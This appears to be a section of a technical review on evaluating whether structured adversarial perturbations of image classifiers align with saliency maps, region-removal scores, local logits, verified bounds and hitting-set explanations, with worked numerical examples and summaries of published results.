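Sadiku and colleagues compared GSE with other attacks using the adversarial saliency map and thresholds from the 50th to the 90th percentile. They ran targeted attacks on 1,000 images for each of three networks: a vision transformer and VGG19 on ImageNet, and a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. GSE consistently scored higher than StrAttack and FWnucl, especially at high thresholds. All three of these attacks scored higher than the ungrouped attacks PGD₀ and Sparse-RS. They plotted these results as curves without reporting the values, so it's hard to say how far each attack is above its baseline.

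The comparison also disadvantages attacks that change pixels strongly. The map uses gradients at the original photograph, and the GRS experiments showed that these poorly predict what happens when a pixel changes completely. Sparse-RS, which doesn't use gradients, can make such changes. Its low score may mean that the map misses the pixels that matter for strong changes, rather than that the attack chose its pixels badly.

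Heshmati and colleagues used the same kind of map to test versions of their attack, ATOS, that limit the strength of the changes. They always targeted the least likely label. ATOS scored higher than StrAttack and about the same as the homotopy attack. They ran the homotopy attack only on CIFAR-10, where it succeeded on just 51% of images. They left GSE out of this comparison, so these results don't show whether GSE or ATOS overlaps more with the map. They interpret a higher score as a sign that an attack is more explainable, but this assumes that the map is a correct explanation.

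### Agreement that comes from shared gradients

The adversarial saliency map and the attacks use the same gradients, so some overlap is inevitable. In the linear approximation, the shortest ℓ2 perturbation changes each colour value in proportion to gₜ − g₀. The map equals gₜ·|g₀| where raising the value increases the target class's score and lowers the original class's (gₜ > 0 and g₀ < 0). This product is large only where gₜ − g₀ is also large, so the map's highest points always coincide with strong changes.

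We can estimate the size of this effect using a classifier that has learned nothing. If the logits are linear and gₜ and g₀ are independent standard normal variables, the map is positive for a quarter of the values. The average of (gₜ − g₀)² is 2 over the whole image, but 2 + 4/π ≈ 3.27 over that quarter. The quarter therefore contains 3.27/(4 × 2) = 41% of the squared size, and the score is 0.64. The even baseline is only 0.5, so the perturbation seems to match the map well even for this classifier.

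The 0.64 figure means that a score moderately above the even baseline is weak evidence when the map is an adversarial saliency map. It is not a correction to subtract from published results, because real networks are not linear and their gradients are not independent.

The objection applies much less to class activation maps, which use the features and weights of the last layers but not gradients with respect to the input. RISE doesn't use gradients either, and StrAttack still ranked first when compared against RISE maps. StrAttack's score of 0.77 is therefore better evidence than a similar score against an adversarial saliency map would be.

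### Randomising the network

Some saliency maps hardly depend on the classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change a lot. In another test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

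Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps barely changed even when all the weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no classifier. Other results depended on the measure. Integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the photograph, still showed the outline of a junco (a small bird) after several blocks of layers had random weights. But the correlation with the original map fell to about zero when the comparison included the signs of the values.

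These results are reassuring for the maps used with structured attacks, because those maps are closely related to the methods that passed. The adversarial saliency map is a product of plain gradients. In a network with the pooling layer that a class activation map requires, the gradient of a logit with respect to each feature is proportional to that feature's weight. Grad-CAM therefore gives the same map as the class activation map, except for its scale and the removal of negative values.

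*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the test's result depends on the data. It trained networks on images containing several objects, with the label depending on a known one, so the correct location was clear. Both guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed this version of the test. A map can therefore fail on ordinary photographs partly because each contains only one prominent object, which the map highlights whatever the network's weights are.

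*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) found problems in the opposite direction. Uninformative maps whose pixels vary independently easily score well on the test, since random noise never resembles the original map. Randomising only the upper layers also tends to leave the strongest features in the lower layers strong, so even a faithful map should change only to a limited extent. The paper concludes that the test is inadequate for ranking maps.

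Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a transformer called HiT and found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. It concludes from this that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The result does not establish this, because a map can change completely when the weights are randomised and still highlight the wrong regions in the trained network.

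For structured attacks, it would be more useful to randomise the network and then repeat the whole comparison with a new perturbation and a new map. In the linear example, new random weights would produce a completely different map, which would pass the usual test, but its score would be about 0.64 every time. Only the amount by which the trained network's score exceeds the random network's could reflect something the classifier has learned.

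### When two maps disagree

Even a high score that passes all these checks shows only that two methods agree, which can mean little. For example, the earlier ladybug classifier has two inputs, shell and leaf, and its shortest perturbation toward "leaf beetle" changes the leaf five times as much as the shell.

A gradient-based map marks the leaf, and the perturbation scores 0.98 against it. The same perturbation scores only 0.20 against a contribution-based map, which is closer to a class activation map. That map marks the shell, because the shell adds 1.8 to the ladybug label's lead and the leaf subtracts 0.5. Each map marks half of the input, so a perturbation spread evenly over the input would score 0.71 against either one.

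Both maps correctly show that the classifier is most sensitive at the leaf, but the shell is both necessary and sufficient for the label "ladybug". Because both methods measured the same sensitivity, the score of 0.98 does not confirm that the classifier recognises the ladybug by the leaf, though it would look like strong confirmation. A better map doesn't solve this problem. The investigator has to intervene on the image, for example by removing parts of the perturbation or by confining a new one to the region that the map marks.

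## Removing the perturbation region by region: suppression and promotion

One such intervention is to undo a finished perturbation piece by piece. Xu and colleagues (2019) do this for each 13 × 13 square, or cell, of an ImageNet photograph and record how far the true label's logit recovers and how far the target's logit drops. The two measurements distinguish weakening the evidence for the true label from adding evidence for the target.

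### Scoring one cell

Let x′ be the attacked picture and δᵢ the part of the perturbation in cell i. Undoing that cell leaves the picture x′ − δᵢ. If Z₀ is the true label's logit and Zₜ is the target's, the cell's scores are

suppression = Z₀(x′ − δᵢ) − Z₀(x′),
promotion = Zₜ(x′) − Zₜ(x′ − δᵢ),
ratio = log₂(promotion / suppression).

Suppose removing the perturbation from a cell raises the true label's logit by 1.2 and lowers the target's by 0.3. The ratio is log₂(0.3/1.2) = −2, so the cell mainly suppresses the true label. Xu and colleagues count a cell as suppressing if its ratio is below −1, promoting if it is above 1, and balanced in between.

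The sum of the two scores, here 1.5, is the cell's total effect on the gap between the labels. The optimisation-based attacks in this paper use κ = 1, so they stop increasing the target's lead once it reaches 1. Removing the perturbation from a cell with a total of 1.5 would therefore usually put the true label back ahead of the target. Scoring every cell in a photograph with 529 cells takes 530 runs of the classifier and no gradients.

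The ratio means little for cells with small totals. Xu and colleagues raise any score below a small positive floor to that floor, to avoid dividing by zero or taking the logarithm of a negative number. If the floor is 0.001, a cell with a suppression of 0 and a promotion of 0.008 gets a ratio of 3, the same as a cell with scores of 0.1 and 0.8. A cell that has no effect, or that works against the attack on both labels, gets a ratio of 0 and counts as balanced. Their maps therefore leave out the 30% of perturbed cells with the smallest totals.

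Adding the same number to every logit changes the ratio, even though it leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged. A second network could give the same probabilities as the first, but with undoing the example cell lowering every logit by an extra 0.5. The true label's logit would then rise by 0.7 and the target's would fall by 0.8, so the cell would count as balanced, although its total would still be 1.5. Subtracting the average of all the logits from each one before scoring would give both networks the same result.

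### Stronger changes and larger effects

Xu and colleagues scored 5,000 ImageNet examples using four attacks (IFGSM, Carlini–Wagner, EAD and StrAttack) and two networks (ResNet101 and Inception v3). They correlated the ℓ2 norm of the change in each cell with the cell's total effect. The correlation was highest for StrAttack and lowest for IFGSM, whose changes are nearly uniform in strength and so vary too little to correlate well with effect.

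In *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) measured a region's importance differently, by how much smaller the perturbation can be when the attack may use that region, and found a similar difference. The important regions were usually also the strongly perturbed ones for the ℓ2 attack but usually not for the ℓ∞ attack, although much the same regions were important to both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two attacks' importance maps overlapped by 0.68 to 0.76 and their maps of perturbation strength by 0.47 to 0.67, though each figure comes from only ten pictures.

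StrAttack's high correlation is partly automatic, because unchanged cells have zero strength and undoing them has no effect. Its average perturbation on the ResNet changed 30,823 colour values, which would fit into 61 of the 529 cells. If an attack changed exactly 61 cells, and strength and effect were unrelated among those cells and each had a standard deviation of half its mean, the correlation over all 529 cells would still be about 0.78. Correlating only the changed cells would be more informative.

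Better evidence comes from a second experiment. Xu and colleagues dropped the cells with the smallest totals, up to 30% of the summed effect, and ran each attack again on the cells that remained. These are the averages for the ResNet:

| Attack | Values changed, before | Values changed, after | ℓ2 norm, before | ℓ2 norm, after | Success rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFGSM | 266,031 | 61,055 | 2.63 | 1.87 | 96.7% |
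| Carlini–Wagner | 268,117 | 21,103 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 100% |
| EAD | 66,584 | 20,147 | 1.52 | 1.23 | 100% |
| StrAttack | 30,823 | 18,744 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 100% |

The Carlini–Wagner attack needed to change only 8% of the picture. This suggests that the trimmed perturbations in the group's 2018 test failed mostly because the remaining pixels stayed as they were, not because the attack has to change the whole picture.

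The ℓ2 norm of the Carlini–Wagner perturbation rose by only 4%. In the linear approximation, cells that carry 70% of the effect would need a perturbation 1/√0.7 ≈ 1.20 times as large to produce the full effect alone. The scores therefore identified a good set of cells but underestimated how much of the effect those cells could produce.

### Where suppressing and promoting cells lie

Xu and colleagues compared the positions of the cells with class activation maps. In their examples, suppressing cells lay where the map for the true label was high in the original photograph, and promoting cells lay where the map for the target label was high in the attacked photograph. Where the two areas overlapped, as in a photograph of a bald eagle attacked to be classified as "hen", the cells were mostly balanced. When they attacked the same photograph of a Japanese spaniel using different target labels,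 the positions of the promoting cells changed with the target.

The match for promoting cells is partly circular, as are the interpretability scores measured against the target's map. A photograph of a hamster and a cup avoids some of this problem, because the cup was there before the attack. When the target was "cup", the perturbation suppressed the hamster's region and promoted the cup's. Xu and colleagues show these matches in pictures but don't count how often they occur.

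If promoting cells matter, confining an attack to the true object should make it harder. Xu and colleagues tested this on a photograph of a flatworm with "knot" as the target. They reran StrAttack, allowing changes only in the 30% of the picture where the map for "flatworm" was highest. The attack still worked, but the largest ℓ2 norm in any cell rose from 0.25 to 1.2. They explain that the original perturbation had been adding evidence for "knot" elsewhere in the picture.

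Some of this increase could come from confining the changes to a smaller area. If every cell were equally sensitive and the original changes were spread evenly, confining them to 30% of the picture would raise 0.25 to about 0.83. But area can't be the main constraint in general, because StrAttack's perturbations in the table became slightly smaller when the search confined them to well-chosen cells, and they changed only 7% of the picture. The flatworm's region was large enough but poorly placed for getting the picture classified as a knot. This is only one photograph, but it shows that some of a targeted perturbation may be there only to produce the target label.

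### Effects on hidden units

Suppression and promotion also appear inside the network. A unit in a convolutional network is a single feature map, with a value at every location. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes network dissection, which marks where a unit responds most strongly and compares those areas with the outlines of known concepts, such as "orange", "sofa" or "beach". The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover. Xu and colleagues count a unit as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score is above a low threshold of 0.04.

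The researchers attacked a ResNet152 and ranked the units in four layers by how much the attack changed each unit's marked area. In most comparisons, the units that changed most matched concepts better than randomly chosen units, and this pattern was clearest in the deep layers. When an attack changed an image's label from table lamp to "studio couch", lamp detectors in the deepest of these layers responded less and sofa detectors responded more. When the label changed from airliner to "seashore", an early detector for blue hardly changed, presumably because sky and sea are both blue.

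Xu and colleagues also switched off ten of the most affected concept detectors in the last convolutional layer. Accuracy under a 10-step attack rose from 41.7% to 60.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 78.2% to 75.9%. Switching off ten random units instead left accuracy under attack at 40.5%, so the affected detectors account for much of the attack's effect. Even with those detectors off, a 100-step attack reduced accuracy to 33.6%, so the network is still not safe.

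Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, found the same pattern in a VGG-16 network that classifies scenes. They measured a unit's importance to a class by setting its output to zero. Removing the four most important units for "ski resort", which detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0% (guessing would give 50%). An attack that made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom weakened the output of those four units and strengthened the output of units that detect beds, sofas and people's heads in places where the picture contained none. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were the ones important to the original class or the target class.

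However, single units may be the wrong thing to examine. Szegedy and colleagues argued in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that meaning seems to lie in the whole space of activations rather than in individual units. In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues therefore looked for directions, which are patterns of change across many units. They attacked five networks using eight ImageNet classes and split the resulting changes in a deep layer into three main directions. Moving the activations along one or two of these was typically enough to produce the target label. Many of the directions were similar for all attacks with the same target label, whatever the original class.

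That would mean the internal change is more informative about the target than about the original label. But Mikriukov and colleagues set every decrease in activation to zero before extracting the directions, which discards much of the suppression. The original class might be easier to identify from the decreases. The more recent *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the features of a sparse autoencoder, a model that splits activations into many rarely active parts. It includes images with random noise as a control, which helps separate the effects of an attack from those of any disturbance.

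### When removing one cell at a time fails

Undoing a single cell measures what it adds when all the other cells are still perturbed. This can be misleading if the cells duplicate or depend on each other. The table gives the target's lead over the true label for two imaginary perturbations, each with two cells:

| | Either cell is enough | Both cells are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lead with neither cell perturbed | −2 | −2 |
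| Lead with only one perturbed | 1 | −2 |
| Lead with both perturbed | 1 | 1 |
| Fall in the lead from undoing one cell | 0 | 3 |
| Fall in the lead from undoing both cells | 3 | 3 |

If either cell alone is enough for the attack, each scores 0, even though together they account for all of it. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) warns of the same problem with methods that leave out one input at a time. If both cells are needed, each gets full credit for the shift of 3, so the scores add up to 6.

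An attack that minimises the size of its perturbation should rarely produce exact duplicates, because dropping one would make the perturbation smaller without weakening the attack. If many changed cells score zero, the search probably stopped too early. IFGSM does not minimise size, which may be why the ℓ2 norm of its perturbation fell by 29% when Xu and colleagues ran it on fewer cells.

Dependence is probably more common. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of perturbed pixels that form an edge, where losing a few can spoil the whole pattern. An attack that minimises perturbation size is likely to keep such combinations.

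Undoing both cells together gives the correct total of 3 in both cases. If the single scores add up to less than this total (0), the cells duplicate each other, and if they add up to more (6), the cells depend on each other.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, is a common alternative. It averages what a cell adds over every order in which the cells could join the perturbation. Here it gives each cell 1.5 in both cases, which adds up correctly but hides the difference between them. The interaction between the cells shows the difference:

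lead with both − lead with only the first − lead with only the second + lead with neither.

This is 1 − 1 − 1 − 2 = −3 for the duplicates and 1 + 2 + 2 − 2 = 3 for the dependent pair.

With 529 cells there are 139,656 pairs, which is a lot to test for every photograph. The 2020 paper on transferability proves that the average interaction over all pairs, as defined with Shapley values, can be computed by undoing each cell alone and adding each cell alone to the clean picture, which takes 1,060 runs in total. Interactions can cancel out in the average, but adding cells one at a time is still useful. In the example, adding one cell to the clean picture shifts the lead by 3 for the duplicates and 0 for the dependent pair, the reverse of the result from undoing one cell.

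The joint effect of two cells also depends on the rest of the picture. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* that attacks mainly affect interactions that involve many other pixels. Testing two cells on an otherwise blank picture could therefore miss most of what they do together. They studied attacks that change the whole picture, so this effect may be weaker for compact perturbations.

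The 2021 paper by Wang and colleagues chooses which cells to undo together by merging neighbouring blocks of pixels that interact strongly, and repeats this to form larger components. It then undoes each component as a whole. In ResNets with ordinary training, between 32% and 63% of the components mainly lowered the true label's logit, depending on the network and dataset, and the rest mainly raised the target's. The components often didn't match visible parts. In a photograph of a girl, one covered the neck, the hair and some areas with no obvious meaning. A fixed grid can easily cut through such a component, and then each cell's score depends on a pattern that extends into neighbouring cells.

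### Reading the evidence at each location

Networks that average the last layer's features over the whole grid (global average pooling) allow a different approach, which leaves the perturbation in place. In these networks, a class activation map splits one class's logit among locations. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, does this for all classes at once by applying the final linear layer at each location. Every location then has a full set of logits, and averaging them over the grid gives the network's own logits.

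The local logits contain real information about position. In all five ImageNet classifiers that Karjauv tested, the true class ranked first at one or more locations on the object in over 90% of photographs. For an attack, an investigator can read the grid before and after and compare. Here is an imaginary network with four locations, showing the target's lead at each:

| Location | Before | After | Contribution to the overall shift |
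|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −3 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 9 | 2.5 |
| Average | −2 | 1 | 3 (sum) |

The contributions add up exactly to the overall shift. Splitting each one into the fall in the true label's logit (suppression) and the rise in the target's logit (promotion) gives both values at every location, with two runs of the classifier instead of 530.

Karjauv followed a 20-step attack on one photograph towards the class "sombrero" and found that locations switched to that label progressively. Karjauv attributes the attack's success to the number of locations that switched, but the network averages logits across locations instead of counting labels. In the table, the target wins overall although it leads at only one of four locations, so the size of the change at each location is a better guide to the outcome than the label there.

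This method locates evidence in the last layer but doesn't identify the pixels responsible. The grid is as coarse as a class activation map, and each location also depends on pixels outside its own square. Attention layers spread information further. In the two classifiers that use them, the true class ranked first at one or more background locations in about 90% of photographs, but in only 36% to 38% after Karjauv covered the object. Much of the evidence in the background had therefore come from the object.

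The sum is also exact only if the final layer is linear. When Karjauv gave a ResNet18 a three-layer head instead, its accuracy hardly changed, but the share of object locations with the correct label fell from 52.8% to 16.3%.

Cell removal identifies the pixels that cause a change, and the local logits show where in the last layer that change appears. An investigator could combine them by removing the perturbation from one cell and recomputing the whole grid of local logits, which would show every location that the cell's perturbation affects.

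## Confining the perturbation to a chosen region

Undoing a finished perturbation cell by cell tests only the cells that the attack changed. An investigator who suspects that the classifier relies on a particular region can test it more directly by freezing every pixel outside the region and finding the smallest change inside it that alters the label. The reverse test is to freeze the region and look for the smallest such change outside it. Xu and colleagues' attack on the flatworm photograph, with changes confined to the flatworm, was an informal version of the first test.

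The region should come from a source other than the attack, such as a saliency map or the outline of an object. If the region is the set of pixels changed by an earlier successful perturbation, that perturbation already fits within it, so a second success adds no evidence.

### The smallest change inside and outside a region

Let d(R) be the size of the smallest change inside a region R that alters the label, which is the measure of R's sensitivity. This is the quantity that Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, use to judge whether a region is important. They make two assumptions:

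- If the important features stay fixed, changes to the other features have a weaker influence on the prediction. The smallest change outside an important region should therefore be large.
- If only the important features can change, even small changes easily alter the prediction. The smallest change inside an important region should therefore be small.

Hsieh and colleagues describe the features that meet these criteria as loosely necessary and sufficient, but in this report's terms, both numbers measure sensitivity.

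Adding pixels to a region can never raise d(R), so a fair comparison needs regions of equal size. A random set of the same number of pixels is a useful baseline. In the linear approximation, a random tenth of the pixels has about a tenth of the squared gradient norm, so the smallest ℓ2 change to those pixels that alters the classification is about √10 ≈ 3.2 times the smallest such change to the whole picture.

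### A region that contributes nothing

A linear classifier with three inputs, a, b and c, shows what d(R) measures. Suppose the inputs can take any value and the correct label's lead over the other label is 3a + 4b + c. The first region contains a and b, and the second contains c. With a = b = 0.2 and c = 0.6, the lead is 2.

The smallest ℓ2 change that closes this lead is the lead divided by the norm of the weights in the region. For the first region this is 2/√(3² + 4²) = 2/5 = 0.4, which lowers a by 0.24 and b by 0.32. For the second region it is 2/1 = 2. (These changes bring the two labels level, and anything slightly larger changes the label.)

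Now set a and b to 0 and raise c to 2, so that the lead is still 2:

| | First region | Second region |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the lead | 0 | 2 |
| Smallest change that closes the lead | 0.4 | 2 |

All the evidence for the label now comes from the second region, but the classifier is still five times as sensitive to the first region. The smallest changes depend only on the lead and the weights, both of which are the same as before.

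If pixel values were limited to between 0 and 1, a and b could not fall below 0. A black region can still be sensitive if making it brighter lowers the label's score, as it would with weights of −3 and −4. For example, when Hsieh and colleagues looked for the pixels that led a classifier to label a handwritten 1 correctly, their method marked some of the black background to the left of the 1, where extra white pixels would turn it into a 4 or a 7.

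A contribution of zero doesn't prove that a classifier ignores a region either. Many explanation methods multiply a measure of influence by the difference between a feature and a reference value. Hsieh and colleagues prove that these methods assign a contribution of zero to any feature that equals its reference value, however important it is. If the reference is black, a dog's black coat gets a contribution of zero even if the classifier recognises the dog by its coat.

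For a linear classifier, the reverse test adds nothing to the first search, apart from the effect of pixel limits. If two regions A and B make up the whole input, then 1/d(A)² + 1/d(B)² = 1/d(whole)², which here is 6.25 + 0.25 = 6.5, so d(B) follows from d(A) and d(whole). For a network, the reverse test can reveal interactions between the two regions.

### Ranking pixels by the smallest change

Hsieh and colleagues apply their criteria to methods that rank features by importance. They take the top 5% of features as the region, then the top 10%, and so on up to 45%. At each size they estimate the smallest ℓ2 change inside the region and the smallest outside it, and they summarise each curve by the area under it. A good ranking has a small area for changes inside the region and a large one for changes outside it.

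They also search for a better ranking of the features. A simple greedy method starts with an empty region and adds the features that individually most improve the criterion. This overlooks features that matter only in combination, such as the pixels that form a stroke. Their improved version, Greedy-AS, draws 5,000 random subsets of the remaining features, adds each subset separately to the region and estimates the smallest change. It then uses linear regression to estimate each feature's average effect on the result, adds the best 5% to the region and repeats.

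These are the areas under the curves, averaged over 100 examples. SHAP is a common method based on Shapley values.

| Ranking | MNIST, inside | MNIST, outside | ImageNet, inside | ImageNet, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 82.8 | 98.0 | 44.0 | 31.6 |
| Plain gradient | 91.7 | 88.0 | 45.5 | 27.1 |
| Simple greedy | 171.6 | 83.6 | 58.5 | 21.2 |
| SHAP | 101.5 | 75.5 | 60.0 | 18.3 |
| Random | 193.8 | 64.4 | 56.1 | 18.0 |

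Greedy-AS did best, as expected, because it optimises the measure directly. The plain gradient came close, and on ImageNet the difference between them was not statistically significant for changes inside the region. The gradient took 0.024 seconds per picture, while Greedy-AS took 136 seconds to find the top 20% of features. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that the gradient does well because it needs no reference value. Another likely reason is that networks are roughly linear over small changes, and ranking features by gradient size is optimal for a linear classifier.

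Simple greedy and SHAP were both worse than random at finding sensitive regions on ImageNet. For a linear classifier, simple greedy would also have been optimal, so its failure must come from interactions between pixels or from attacks that missed the smallest change.

The team also tested the rankings by filling in the top-ranked pixels and measuring how far the score for the label fell. The results depended heavily on the fill color. On MNIST, where a lower area under the curve is better, SHAP scored 66 with black filling and 648 with white, while Greedy-AS scored 252 and 224. SHAP used black as its reference value, so the test partly measured whether the fill color matched the method's reference value.

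Greedy-AS passes a weight-randomisation test, but the regions it selects are unstable. Hsieh and colleagues searched for the small change to each MNIST image that most altered which pixels were selected as the top 20%. On average, 61% of the originally selected pixels dropped out, compared with 45% for the plain gradient. They suggest that the network's own sensitivity may be the cause, but the exact outline of such a region means little either way.

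### What verification adds

Hsieh and colleagues estimate each minimum perturbation with an attack, projected gradient descent, so their figures are upper bounds. If an attack succeeds with a change of 0.5 in one region and 0.8 in another, the first region looks more sensitive, but a better attack might succeed in the second with 0.3. Verification gives lower bounds, so if it proves that no change smaller than 0.6 works in the second region, the first is certainly more sensitive.

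*Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) introduces EVA, an explanation method built from such bounds. EVA limits the change in each input and computes a guaranteed range for every logit. Subtracting the lowest possible logit of the original label from the highest possible logit of any other label gives an upper bound on how far another label could lead. If this bound is negative, no perturbation within the limit can change the label. EVA then freezes a region, recomputes the bound and scores the region by how far the bound falls.

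In the linear example, each input can change by at most 0.1. The other label starts 2 behind and can gain at most 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.8, so the bound is −1.2 and the predicted label cannot change. Freezing the first region lowers the bound to −1.9, and freezing the second lowers it to −1.3. The regions' scores are the sizes of these drops, 0.7 and 0.1.

The bounds are exact here, but they become looser in a network. Suppose two units in one layer both copy the same input, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a method that tracks only the range of each unit lets each copy vary by 0.1 independently and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up over many layers.

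The score also lacks the guarantee that each bound has, because the difference between two upper bounds is not itself a bound. A region may score highly because freezing it tightens the bound. Fel and colleagues found that tighter bounds did improve EVA's results on MNIST. The simplest method gave an average upper bound of 4.58, and a combination of three methods reduced it to 1.55. That is still positive, so on average the analysis could not rule out a change of label.

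The networks in these tests were small. The MNIST network had five fully connected layers, and the CIFAR-10 network, which had 75% accuracy, had three convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. For VGG16 on ImageNet, Fel and colleagues estimated the ranges in the second-to-last layer from random perturbations and computed verified bounds only for the rest of the network. As they acknowledge, this version has no guarantee.

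EVA was about 260 times as fast as Greedy-AS on MNIST and 360 times as fast on CIFAR-10. But on Hsieh and colleagues' measure for changes inside the region, where lower is better, EVA scored 0.069 on MNIST and 0.025 on CIFAR-10, barely better than the plain gradient (0.071 and 0.026) and worse than Greedy-AS (0.061 and 0.013). Fel and colleagues point out that this measure favours Greedy-AS because both use the same attack. For someone studying a particular region, the most useful part of this approach is the lower bound, which can confirm that one region is less sensitive than another.

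### Sufficient regions must overlap every successful attack

The two searches are also logically connected. Suppose a classifier labels a picture "ladybug" whenever the head is intact or the shell and legs are both intact. A part is intact if it keeps its original pixel values, and the label holds whatever values the other parts take.

| Smallest sets that guarantee the label | Smallest sets that can change it |
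|---|---|
| head | head and shell |
| shell and legs | head and legs |

Each set on the left shares at least one part with every set on the right, and would no longer do so if any of its parts were removed. This makes it a minimal hitting set of the sets on the right. Each set on the right is also a minimal hitting set of the sets on the left. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) gives an example with the same structure for a classifier made of simple rules.

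*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) proved a general version for rules that hold over all possible inputs. The version for a single input, which applies to the ladybug, comes from *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020). Both papers build on Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faulty systems.

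Any set of pixels that guarantees the label must share at least one pixel with every successful structured perturbation. Otherwise, the perturbation could change the label while leaving the set untouched, which contradicts the guarantee. For example, if changing a single square is enough to change the label, every set that guarantees the label must include part of that square. *Towards Formal XAI* (2022) states this result for single features.

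The 2019 paper illustrates the relation with a small network that distinguishes 5 from 6. The experimenters fixed every pixel in a picture of a 5 except for a patch of 20, each of which could be black or white. Keeping any one of the 20 black guaranteed the label "5", so the only way to get a "6" was to turn all 20 white.

These guarantees originally covered changes of any size. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, proved that the relation still holds when the perturbation has a size limit. The limit can change which features matter. In their example, a classifier outputs 1 if x₁ is between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃, and the input is (1, 1, 1). If the total change is at most 1, only x₁ can change the output on its own, and fixing x₁ guarantees the label. If the limit is 3, any of the three features can change the output on its own,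 and all of them must be fixed to guarantee the label.

They also describe how to find a sufficient set using any tool that searches for adversarial examples. The method starts with all features fixed and frees them one at a time, fixing a feature again if the tool then finds an adversarial example. This takes one search per feature, or one per square if the features are squares. The final set is guaranteed to be sufficient only if the tool finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. If an ordinary attack misses one, the set may be too small. According to Huang and Marques-Silva, exact methods that didn't use such tools had handled only networks with a few tens of units.

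### Patches away from the object

Even when the overlap result holds for a classifier, it may give no useful information about a photograph. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown and colleagues made printable patches that cause classifiers to report a chosen label, and the same patch works when placed in many different scenes. In *LaVAN* (2018), Karmon and colleagues confined visible noise to 2% of the picture and kept it off the main object. The noise fooled Inception v3 at a high rate and also worked on other pictures and in other positions.

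A small background region can therefore control the label even if it had no effect on the original classification. This is strong evidence against treating a classifier's sensitivity to a region as reliance on it. The same noise works in several positions, so we can infer little from its success in one position about what that part of the photograph contains.

A rough calculation shows why such small regions are enough. In a 299 × 299 pixel image, 2% of the area holds about 5,400 colour values. If each changes by 0.5 in the most harmful direction, the region can close a logit gap of 10 as long as the gradient's average magnitude is about 0.004 per value. This assumes that the network is linear over large changes, which it isn't, but it shows how many weak effects can add up.

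It also limits the use of hitting sets. A set of pixels that guaranteed the label against visible patches would have to include pixels from every place where a patch could succeed. If patches succeed almost everywhere, the set must cover so much of the picture that it is too spread out to identify a particular region. Limiting the size of each change makes the test more selective, because fewer regions can change the label.

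An investigator can check for this problem by repeating the confined search in several background regions of the same size and shape. If similar changes alter the label there too, the chosen region isn't special. The investigator can also replace the region's contents with material from other photographs. If dozens of ordinary patches of sky leave the label unchanged and only an optimised pattern alters it, the classifier is vulnerable there but probably makes little use of what the region normally shows.

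### Small sets of pixels that keep the label

A classifier can rely on the background. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal least reduced a network's confidence in its label, until only 5% of the pixels remained, or about 51 of the 1,024 in a CIFAR-10 picture.

A ResNet18 trained on ordinary pictures classified 94.8% of these reduced pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% of complete ones. With a random 5% of the pixels, its accuracy was 10.1%, no better than guessing. Four people classified only 19.2% of reduced pictures correctly.

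On ImageNet, with a faster version of the method, Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1% of a picture's pixels to reach 90% confidence. These pixels were often near the edges. For a pizza, they followed the plate and the table, and for a street sign, they included sky. A perturbation in the sky may therefore reveal something the classifier uses. Structured attacks could easily miss this kind of reliance, because a group penalty discourages changes to scattered pixels.

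But these pixel sets also come from a search that can exploit quirks of one network. When Carter and colleagues gave one ResNet18's reduced pictures to a second ResNet18, it classified only 25.8% of them correctly. If the pixels carried obvious evidence of the class, the second network should have classified far more of the pictures correctly.

Carter and colleagues answer this objection by training new networks on the reduced pictures alone. The new networks reached 95.0% accuracy on reduced test pictures, compared with 51.3% for networks trained and tested on random pixels. They conclude that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns. However, the selection depends on the first network's predicted label, so the new networks may have learned the pixels' arrangement instead of their colours. Training another network on the arrangement alone, with every selected pixel white, would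 test this.

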